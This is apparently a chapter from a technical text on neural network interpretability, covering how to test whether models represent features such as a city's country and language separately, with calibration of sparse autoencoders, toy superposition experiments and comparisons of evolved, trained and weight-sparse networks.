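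Testing a map on new inputs only rules out maps that memorise. The map in the two-neuron example works on every possible input because it computes a product. A flexible map could also learn a general rule for the task and apply it to new names, even if the network never learned that rule. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a convincing separation, and the result depends on the range of new inputs tested.

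### The network's own later layers as the reader

Each of these answers leaves something for the investigator to choose, such as a degree, a measure of complexity or a range of inputs. The network's own later layers provide a less arbitrary standard, because they determine which differences in the activations affect its behaviour. Baker and colleagues make the related point, in their retina example, that an object's identity could be usable for the person whose brain decodes the signals even if an outside observer with less computing power can't extract it.

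If the later layers are the reference, a separating map should meet two conditions. It should use only operations that the next layers can perform, and the edited vectors should resemble those that the network produces on ordinary inputs. The lookup table fails the second condition by design, because after a swap that creates a new combination, its inverse returns only vectors that no unedited input produces.

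The two-neuron circuit fails on the first point. Its output depends only on e₁e₂, and e₁ can't be recovered from that product alone. Lee and Kondor make this precise for linear readers by treating two activation vectors as equivalent if no probe in a given set distinguishes them. If the next layer's weights take the place of the probes, only the circuit's second neuron remains. The network therefore does not use e₁ and e₂ as separate variables, even if an outside map can separate them.

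A nonlinear map that changed a city's language but not its country in Llama2-7B would be more convincing if it also passed two tests. The investigator could give Toronto the language of Montreal and check whether the edited vector falls within the normal range for French-speaking Canadian cities. The same kind of map should also fail on a copy of the model with random weights.

Using the network's own later layers as the separating map makes entanglement much closer to a fact about the network, since the network supplies both the activations and the map. But the later layers don't apply a single map. One neuron may respond to the country alone and another to a mixture of country and language. The investigator also has to decide how many layers to include. The next layer alone may be too weak a decoder, while all the remaining layers together form a powerful nonlinear one, and almost anything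 the network eventually uses could then count as separate.

In practice, the investigator also needs a threshold for which effects matter. In a typical transformer, the next layer's weights read at least as many directions as the activation vector has entries, so almost every direction has some effect. Deciding whether an edited vector looks ordinary takes another threshold, and may be impossible for combinations that hardly exist, such as a French-speaking city in Japan.

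The later layers can also change while the activations they read stay the same. The variable e₁ plays no part in the two-neuron circuit's present behaviour, but if someone retrained only the output weights to report whether the first pair matches, the circuit could take the answer directly from the unused neuron.

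## Testing the tools on networks whose structure is known

To interpret a tool's success or failure at separating country from language in Llama2-7B, an investigator needs to know how often the tool fails on separable features and how often it finds a separation where there is none. Nobody can measure these rates directly on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Researchers therefore test their tools on cases where they know the answer. These include positive controls, in which the features are separable and the tool should succeed, and negative controls, in which the tool should fail because there is nothing to find.

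### Planted features

The simplest positive control uses artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each example. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They counted a planted direction as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

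When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number of active entries, recovered 3 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost nothing. The TopK result shows that the data were sufficient to find the directions, so the other three SAEs failed because of limits in their methods.

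In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of examples and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Since no method found the remaining features, this experiment can't show whether a better method would have found them or whether the data contained too few examples of them.

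These rates may not apply to language models. The typical interference with 20 active features in 100 dimensions is √(20/100), or 0.45, by the earlier formula, which is nearly half the size of the signal. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it would need about 460 active features to reach the same level. In that respect the test may be too hard. But the planted features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlated features to be more difficult.

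*SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes correlations and hierarchies among its features. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs have only 4,096 entries, so they can't learn every feature. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on it and paired their entries with planted directions. The average cosine similarity of the pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs. Cosine similarity measures how close the matches are, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.

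An SAE can reconstruct activations well but recover few of the network's features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them, with about one active at a time on average. TopK SAEs with 4 active entries found the directions of all 22. With 13 active entries, the reconstruction error was 34 times lower, but the SAEs found only 11% of the directions, so choosing the SAE with the lowest error would have meant choosing the worst dictionary.

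An entry can also have the right direction but never be active when its feature is present. Bal found this for 2 of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and for 17 of 22 in a degraded one. One cause is that the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the matching score doesn't depend on sign. A single entry then matches both features, but its ReLU is active for only one. A recovery rate should therefore count a feature only if its entry has the right direction and is active at the right times.

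### Networks with known variables

Planted features test whether a tool can find directions, but no network computes anything with them. Compiled transformers let investigators test a tool on a known computation. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and others released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights, so the investigator knows which variables each layer computes. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, so these networks have no superposition unless someone compresses them afterwards. Without superposition, they are an easy test. A tool that fails on one is unlikely to work on a trained network, but passing is weak evidence that it can handle overlapping features.

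Board games offer trained networks with partly known structure. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and others trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from chess transcripts. They measured how well single entries classified properties of the board, and how well a set of precise entries reconstructed the whole board:

| Method | Single properties | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
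| Best SAE, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The random transformer is the negative control, and its low scores show that the SAEs mostly found something the network had learned. The probes are the positive control, and they recover the board state almost perfectly, so the gap between the SAEs and the probes comes from a limit of the SAEs.

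For more abstract concepts of chess strategy, it was harder to tell whether the SAEs' failures came from the method or the network. The linear probes also fell below an F1 score of 0.95 on 6 of 15 concepts, and the SAEs did worst on these same concepts. The network may represent them poorly, which could explain part of the SAEs' failure.

The study also found a misleadingly high score. At layer 1, where probes detected little information about the board, the SAE entries still reconstructed it with a score of 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares. The entries had scored well because many pieces had not moved.

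### Too little training can look like superposition

Sometimes the tool works, but the network is a poor example. Bal, an independent researcher, repeated the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, including a version with 20 features and 20 dimensions. That network can give every feature its own dimension, so it is a negative control for superposition.

For directions of length 1, the score Bal used is

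D = 1 / (1 + sum of squared overlaps with the other directions)

A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and Bal counted scores between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposition. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features counted as superposed when each was zero on 95% of examples, and about 82% when each was zero on 99%. Bal suspected a mistake and trained the networks in the 99% case for 8,000 steps instead. Every feature then had its own dimension in all three runs.

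The sparsest features appear in the fewest training examples, so the network learns them slowly. Before training, the feature directions are random. With 20 random directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with the other 19 add up to about 19/20. This gives a score of about 0.51, so an untrained network already looks fully superposed.

The directions did overlap in the under-trained network, so the measurement was correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the network had found an efficient way to share dimensions. Rare features in a language model could be similarly under-trained, but investigators have no version of the model with room for every feature to compare it with. If they have training checkpoints, they can at least check whether the overlap is still shrinking.

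### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Researchers can also wrongly infer a shared code from a network's low loss. Shi and colleagues review three studies that disagree about this and share a senior author. In the first, Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A fixed random embedding turned the features into a vector, and a residual connection carried that vector past the neurons to the output.

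A simple strategy is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this strategy gives, which Braun and others took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and others (2026) found another explanation. The embedding directions overlap, so the residual connection mixes the features. They showed that the task is algebraically equivalent to training a plain network, with no residual connection, on the target

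y = ReLU(f) + Mf

Here M is the embedding's matrix of inner products minus the identity matrix, so it contains the overlaps. The term Mf is linear, and a neuron can reduce the error in Mf for many outputs at once by computing one weighted sum of the features and adding it to all of those outputs. This lowers the loss without computing any more of the ReLU functions.

When the researchers removed the mixing term by setting M to zero, the network's advantage over the simple strategy disappeared, even if they started from a network trained with the term. The advantage also depended on the scale of the mixing and peaked near 0.03. The neurons' weights were concentrated in the 50 directions where M was largest. These results tie the advantage to the mixing term, but they come from single training runs without error bars. A network built by hand on this principle had a similar pattern of losses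 but didn't match the trained one, so the full mechanism is still unknown.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and trained on the clean target. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the others. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999; it would be exactly 1 if half of the features had no error and the rest had equal errors.

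Raising the errors to a higher power gave a different result. Suppose ignoring a function causes an error of size 1, and sharing neurons causes an error of size e on all 100 functions. With exponent p, the total loss is 50 for ignoring half the functions and 100eᵖ for sharing, so sharing is better if e is below 0.71 for p = 2, or below 0.84 for p = 4. If e is 0.8, for example, sharing is worse under squared error but better under the fourth power.

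In the experiment, exponents from 2.5 to 8 spread the error almost evenly across features, with ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. In the network trained with an exponent of 4, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the largest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

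This intervention is much better evidence of a shared code than a low loss is. The code is imperfect, since its outputs rise only about 0.81 times as fast as they should, and the result covers one small task. But a network with 50 neurons can learn to compute 100 functions approximately, and whether it does depends on both its size and the training loss.

### SAEs on random networks and with random parts

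An SAE trained on a randomly initialised transformer is a common negative control. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others in which SAEs found features in such networks too. These features can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing. Its input is still real text, and every "cat" starts from the same random embedding vector, so an SAE feature for "cat" would describe its activations correctly. As with probes, features that appear in both trained and random networks are not evidence of what training produced.

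Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained transformer and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed, and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's vectors were random and fixed, while its thresholds and the decoder learned. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three runs were:

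| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one entry | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a test of how well short descriptions predict when an entry is active, an SAE with random parts scored 0.87 and a trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general.

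Their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each score. The baseline that matches trained SAEs on RAVEL scores lower than they do on probing, and the one that comes closest on probing scores far lower on RAVEL. The fixed directions in the table also depend partly on the data, since the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of the activations. With directions drawn evenly, the variance explained falls to 0.43.

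Directions that stay near their random starting points can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a feature direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows up to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. Fairly small movements are therefore enough for most of the score, but the results with fully fixed directions show that these movements matter.

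The RAVEL results for the other two layers tested, one in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B, are uninformative because trained SAEs (0.51 to 0.53) and the baselines (0.48 to 0.52) all scored close to what an intervention that does nothing scores (about 0.5). Shi and colleagues report that on a different task, finding the right name in a sentence, SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones at controlling GPT-2 small with a few edits.

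### Scores that ignore a scrambled decoder

A scrambled decoder is a more direct negative control for directions. Chanin took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, left its encoder alone and shuffled the decoder's directions among the entries. Each entry was then active at the same times as before but had the wrong direction. Chanin scored this SAE, the original and one with random weights on six evaluations from *SAEBench*:

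| Evaluation | Original | Scrambled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger task set | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores didn't change because they depend only on when each entry is active. They can still be useful for detecting features, but they can't support a claim about feature directions. Even for detection, a score of 0.74 means little, because random weights reach it.

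The other three scores fell. The evidence of a drop is clear for RAVEL and for spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing a few entries stops a probe from relying on, say, gender when it predicts a profession. The evidence is weak for targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the entries for one class damages that class's probe more than the other classes' probes. The original score on that test was 0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.029 over three repetitions, so the fall to 0.004 could partly be noise.

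A score can change when the decoder is scrambled and still be unreliable. On *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin also built a perfect SAE from 4,096 of the planted features and their exact values. Spurious correlation removal scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the evaluation removed 500 entries instead of the usual 10, SAEs with better directions tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation gave scores that had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions. Chanin advises against using either metric.

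Sparse probing tracked the quality of the directions on the synthetic data, but its scores could saturate. With 16 entries per probe, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, even when its average match to the planted directions was only 0.56. RAVEL can't be tested this way, because it needs a language model that answers questions about real entities.

Random variation limits all these comparisons. Chanin repeated each evaluation five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to show a real difference. The threshold was 0.004 for RAVEL and 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 entries removed, where the average score was only 0.094. In a comparison of four versions of one SAE design, only 7 of 34 scores differed between versions by more than chance variation.

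### A calibration procedure

Calibration should start with positive controls that resemble the real case. For a method that analyses activations, the investigator can add two artificial features to the network's recorded activations and check whether the method finds both. The artificial features should be about as common, strong and correlated as the pair in question, because recovery in the synthetic tests depends heavily on how common a feature is.

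Artificial features don't work for testing intervention methods, because the model's later layers have not learned to respond to them. Investigators can instead use attributes that the same model is known to represent separately. In Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS separated language from continent, so if another method can't separate these two, its results provide little evidence about whether the model entangles language and country.

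The negative controls should match the claim:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| There are two separate features | plant one direction and label it as two features |
| The network learned the feature | run the tool on a randomly initialised copy |
| The SAE learned the right directions | fix the directions at random, or scramble the decoder |
| The network lacks room | train a wider version, for long enough |
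| The network computes more than a baseline can | remove everything else from the target that could lower the loss |

If an investigator tests hundreds of SAE entries at once, some will pass by chance. To deal with this, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each of 512 entries an artificial copy, called a knockoff, with similar correlations but no link to the label, which was the sentiment of a sentence. An entry counted only if it was more useful than its copy by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10% or less. 129 entries passed, so about 13 of them may be false. The guarantee relies on approximating the entries' activities with a bell curve, which fits poorly when many of them are exactly zero. Failing the test doesn't show that an entry carries no information about sentiment, although Enkhbayar describes the other 383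 as noise.

A report of a failed separation should include the tool's results on both separable and inseparable control pairs. Suppose a tool separates 70 of 100 separable pairs and wrongly claims to separate 3 of 100 inseparable ones. It fails on 30% of separable pairs and 97% of inseparable ones, so a failure is 3.2 times as likely when the pair is inseparable as when it is separable. An investigator who began with even odds should put the probability of inseparability at about 76%. With only 100 separable pairs, the 30% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

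The same calculation shows that an SAE's failure to find a direction for a feature can be weak evidence that the network has none. In the more realistic synthetic test, three of the four SAE designs missed about 92% of the planted features. If an investigator starts with even odds that the network has a direction for a feature, and an SAE with that miss rate finds none, the probability that there is none rises only from 50% to 52%. With the 57% miss rate of TopK, the fourth design, it rises to 64%. Both figures assume that an SAE never finds a direction that isn't there, and false positives would make the increases smaller.

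When several tools fail to separate a pair of attributes, the additional failures strengthen the evidence for entanglement only if the tools have different weaknesses. If five methods each missed 30% of separable pairs independently, all five would fail on only 0.2% of them, but if they always missed the same pairs, all five would fail on 30%. The five supervised methods that failed on country and language in Llama2-7B shared the same restricted search, so their failures are probably far from independent. Running all five on pairs known to be separable in the model would show how often they fail together.

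## Comparing networks that do the same task

Investigators can partly compensate for a method's errors by applying it to two networks and comparing the results. Suppose two networks give the same outputs, and a method with fixed settings separates country from language in the first network but not in the second. A weakness of the method that affects both networks equally can't explain this, so unless the results vary by chance between runs, the difference must come from the networks.

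The networks may still differ in format rather than separability. In the earlier example of two neurons, one network could hold f₁ and f₂ in separate neurons while another holds the same code rotated by 45 degrees. A method that examines one neuron at a time would find separate features only in the first network, but a method that allows rotations would find them in both. The investigator should therefore try a method that suits the second network's format before concluding that it entangles the features.

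### Two networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel covers all its possible inputs, so the researchers could check that two networks behave the same everywhere. They could also display each neuron's activity as an image.

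The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the most appealing. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced new images by changing the weights of the networks that had generated the chosen ones and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, but one lineage produced a picture of a skull.

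Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original. They repeated the procedure with a butterfly and an apple.

Changing a single weight had different effects in the evolved and trained networks. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the face symmetric. In the trained skull network, the changes distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without changing the rest of the apple. In the trained apple network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

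The researchers call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what a single one could do, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. The researchers hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large language models too.

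Two networks can produce identical outputs even if only one of them is fractured. Suppose one network computes u = |x| and outputs wu, while another outputs w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x). If all the weights are 1, both networks output |x|. Raising w to 1.5 scales the first network's output by 1.5 for every x, but raising w₁ to 1.5 scales the second's only for positive x.

This kind of entanglement concerns weights, whereas an interchange intervention changes activations. A network's features could be easy to read even if changing its weights has disorderly effects. Kumar and colleagues care about weights because further training changes them, so a network with orderly weights should learn new things more easily.

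### Objections to the comparison

The evidence is mostly visual. The paper gives no score for how orderly a change is, and the researchers chose which weights to show. They say they tried to present both kinds of network favourably and representatively, and they published the full set of changes for others to check.

They also tested whether a rotation would make the trained network look orderly. They changed a column of a weight matrix in a random direction, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still broke down. Principal component analysis made the trained network's neurons look only slightly more organised. Networks trained with only ReLU activations, instead of the evolved networks' mix of sine, Gaussian and other functions, were also disorderly.

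But the test may favour the evolved networks for another reason. NEAT works by changing weights, and Picbreeder's users kept the pictures that still appealed to them after such changes. If any change to a network's weights ruined its picture, users would have kept few of its descendants. The evolved networks had therefore already passed many rounds of something close to the test that Kumar and colleagues applied. The difference between the networks is real, but a test based on weight changes is likely to favour the evolved ones.

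The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because the two procedures differ in several ways. Picbreeder used human choices, started with small networks and produced symmetric images long before it produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent.

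The most serious objection is that these networks are tiny and unusual. Each one draws a single picture and is trained on every pixel of it, so it never has to generalise. A network trained on thousands of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, but the researchers leave that experiment for future work.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" relies on inconsistent behaviour as its evidence of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Such examples are weak evidence of what is inside the model, because wrong answers can have many causes and the skull networks show that right answers don't rule out a fracture.

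The evolved and trained networks had the same architecture, so the study does establish the narrower point that this architecture can implement the orderly solution but training didn't produce it.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Changing the training procedure can change how a language model organises its computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

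"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, it looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node frozen at its average activation. At similar pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model depended on them.

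The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model therefore stores the presence of a quotation mark and its type in separate neurons.

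The method counts connections between individual neurons and channels, so the factor of 16 doesn't measure how much more entangled the dense models are. In the rotated two-neuron code, reading f₁ takes two connections instead of one, though the features are just as separable. Some of the dense models' extra connections may have a similar cause.

Errors on long lists suggest that the dense and sparse models are more alike than their circuits are. The sparse model's circuit for counting nested brackets averages over all earlier tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause errors. The full sparse model made these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability.

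They also trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from the activations of an existing dense model. When they edited the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and mapped the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model could therefore respond to a linear edit of at least one concept, even without a neuron for it.

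Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially on harder tasks. Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them more capable and their circuits smaller, so width matters as well as sparsity.

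In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of the text didn't count.

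On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. These models differ in many ways. A closer comparison used two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. One had about 98% of its weights set to zero. The rates were 9.6% for this sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

Removing single weights also works better as a test of sparse models than of dense ones. A dense model spreads its work over many more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to describe or measure. The result shows that single weights are more meaningful units in sparse models, but some combination of weights might be equally meaningful in dense ones.

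### More examples of a rare feature

Training data can also affect entanglement when the architecture stays the same. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model learns a clearer representation of toxic language when trained on more of it. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other feature.

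They first trained small transformers of width 4 on sequences with 12 features. When one group of features was rare in the data, it was more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, its entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

Limited width explains only part of this overlap of 0.8. By the Welch bound, 12 directions in four dimensions must have a largest overlap of at least 0.43. A largest overlap of 0.5 is achievable with (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0) and the ten other directions made by moving their two nonzero entries to other positions. Every pair of these has a cosine similarity of 0, 0.5 or −0.5. The remaining overlap must come from the task or the training, perhaps because some features are useful together.

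The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained linear probes to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head. Average probe accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, and probes on more of its heads had high accuracy.

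The models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default but were easier to steer away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 attention heads along the probes' directions as the models wrote. With this steering, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text increased, then rose. They also report a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than other methods achieved.

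This evidence about entanglement is indirect, because the researchers measured how well probes could read toxicity in Olmo-1B, not how much its direction overlapped with those of other features. A feature can become easier to read because its signal is stronger, even if the overlap is unchanged. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. But all the models had the same width, so width can't explain the differences between them.

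### A penalty on activity

In some simple networks, a small change to the training objective provably determines whether neurons mix features. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) considered neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of independent factors plus a constant. Activity can't be negative, as with firing rates in the brain, and the network must keep a fixed total variance, which prevents all activity from being zero. They proved that in the network with the lowest average squared activity, which they call energy, each neuron represents at most one factor.

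An example with two neurons shows why. Suppose factors e₁ and e₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron holds one factor, adding 1 is enough to keep its activity nonnegative. Each neuron's average energy is then the factor's variance plus the square of the constant, or 1/3 + 1, so the two neurons together use about 2.67.

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons hold 0.71(e₁ + e₂) and 0.71(e₂ − e₁). Their variance is the same, but each can fall as low as −1.41 when both factors take extreme values. The constant must therefore rise to 1.41, which raises the total energy to 4.67, so the energy penalty favours the original code.

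A second theorem extends the result to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct them. The published version was wrong, and a later correction adds the assumption that activity depends linearly on the factors. Without that assumption, four neurons can hold the positive and negative parts of 0.71(e₁ + e₂) and 0.71(e₁ − e₂). This code mixes both factors in every neuron, yet its energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code under the same conditions. Holding the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ separately would take the same energy, so the energy penalty doesn't favour either code with this nonlinearity.

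The correction matters because a ReLU, the usual way to keep activity from going negative, also makes the second code possible. The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks trained with the penalties on activity and weights separated the factors in their later layers, though the early layers remained mixed when the data were nonlinear. In shallow linear networks, removing any one of the constraints led to mixed neurons.

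The second theorem assumes at least as many neurons as factors, so it explains why neurons can specialise in single factors, but not how features behave in superposition. It also assumes that the factors are independent. In a simulated navigation task, the networks separated location from objects when the objects moved between trials, but mixed the two when the objects stayed in the same places. Country and language are strongly correlated, so an energy penalty might not separate them.

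### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Comparing superposition across real networks requires an estimate of how many features each one uses. A proposal from 2025 is to train an SAE on each network and measure the entropy of its activity. If entry i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, then

effective number of features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active entries count as four features. If one entry has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, the four count as about 2.6 features. Dividing this count by the width gives a score that should exceed 1 when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

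The measure is circular because it treats the SAE's entries as the network's features, and whether they are is often the question. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common and the network has a width of six. An SAE with one entry for each colour and one for each shape gives 6 effective features and a score of 1. An SAE with one entry for each combination gives 9 and a score of 1.5, although the network hasn't changed.

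Even with the same SAE design, two networks with the same number of features can get different scores, because the SAE may absorb or merge more features in the network whose features are more correlated. The ranking of two networks is more credible if it stays the same across dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and random seeds, and if the SAEs recover planted features equally well in both. Better evidence comes from a measurement that doesn't use an SAE, such as training a wider copy of each network to see whether the overlap disappears.

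### Which entanglement width makes unavoidable

When a network has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap, but the width doesn't determine which ones. In the example with 12 features in four dimensions, a network could give any two features their own perpendicular dimensions. In a network this narrow, that would greatly increase the overlap among the other ten, which would have to share the remaining two dimensions. Their largest overlap would be 0.95 even in the best arrangement, instead of 0.5.

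In a wide network, reserving two dimensions for country and language barely affects the other features. With 65,536 hypothetical features and a width of 4,096, it raises the minimum overlap for the remaining features by less than 0.1%. This supports the earlier conclusion that width alone doesn't explain why Llama2-7B would entangle this pair.

Much of the entanglement in these studies therefore came from training, and different training could have avoided it. The skull network had room for a more orderly solution, and the small transformers' features overlapped more than their width required. In networks with enough neurons for all the factors, penalties on activity changed whether neurons mixed them. For weight-sparse transformers, it is less clear how much of the entanglement came from training and how much from limited width, because sparsity and width both helped.

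Llama2-7B and Llama-3.1 8B both have a width of 4,096, so they would make a useful comparison for country and language. An investigator could run multi-task DAS on both models with the same cities, prompts and settings, and score the country-language pair on its own. If the method separated the two attributes only in Llama-3.1 8B, limited width could not explain why they stayed together in Llama2-7B.
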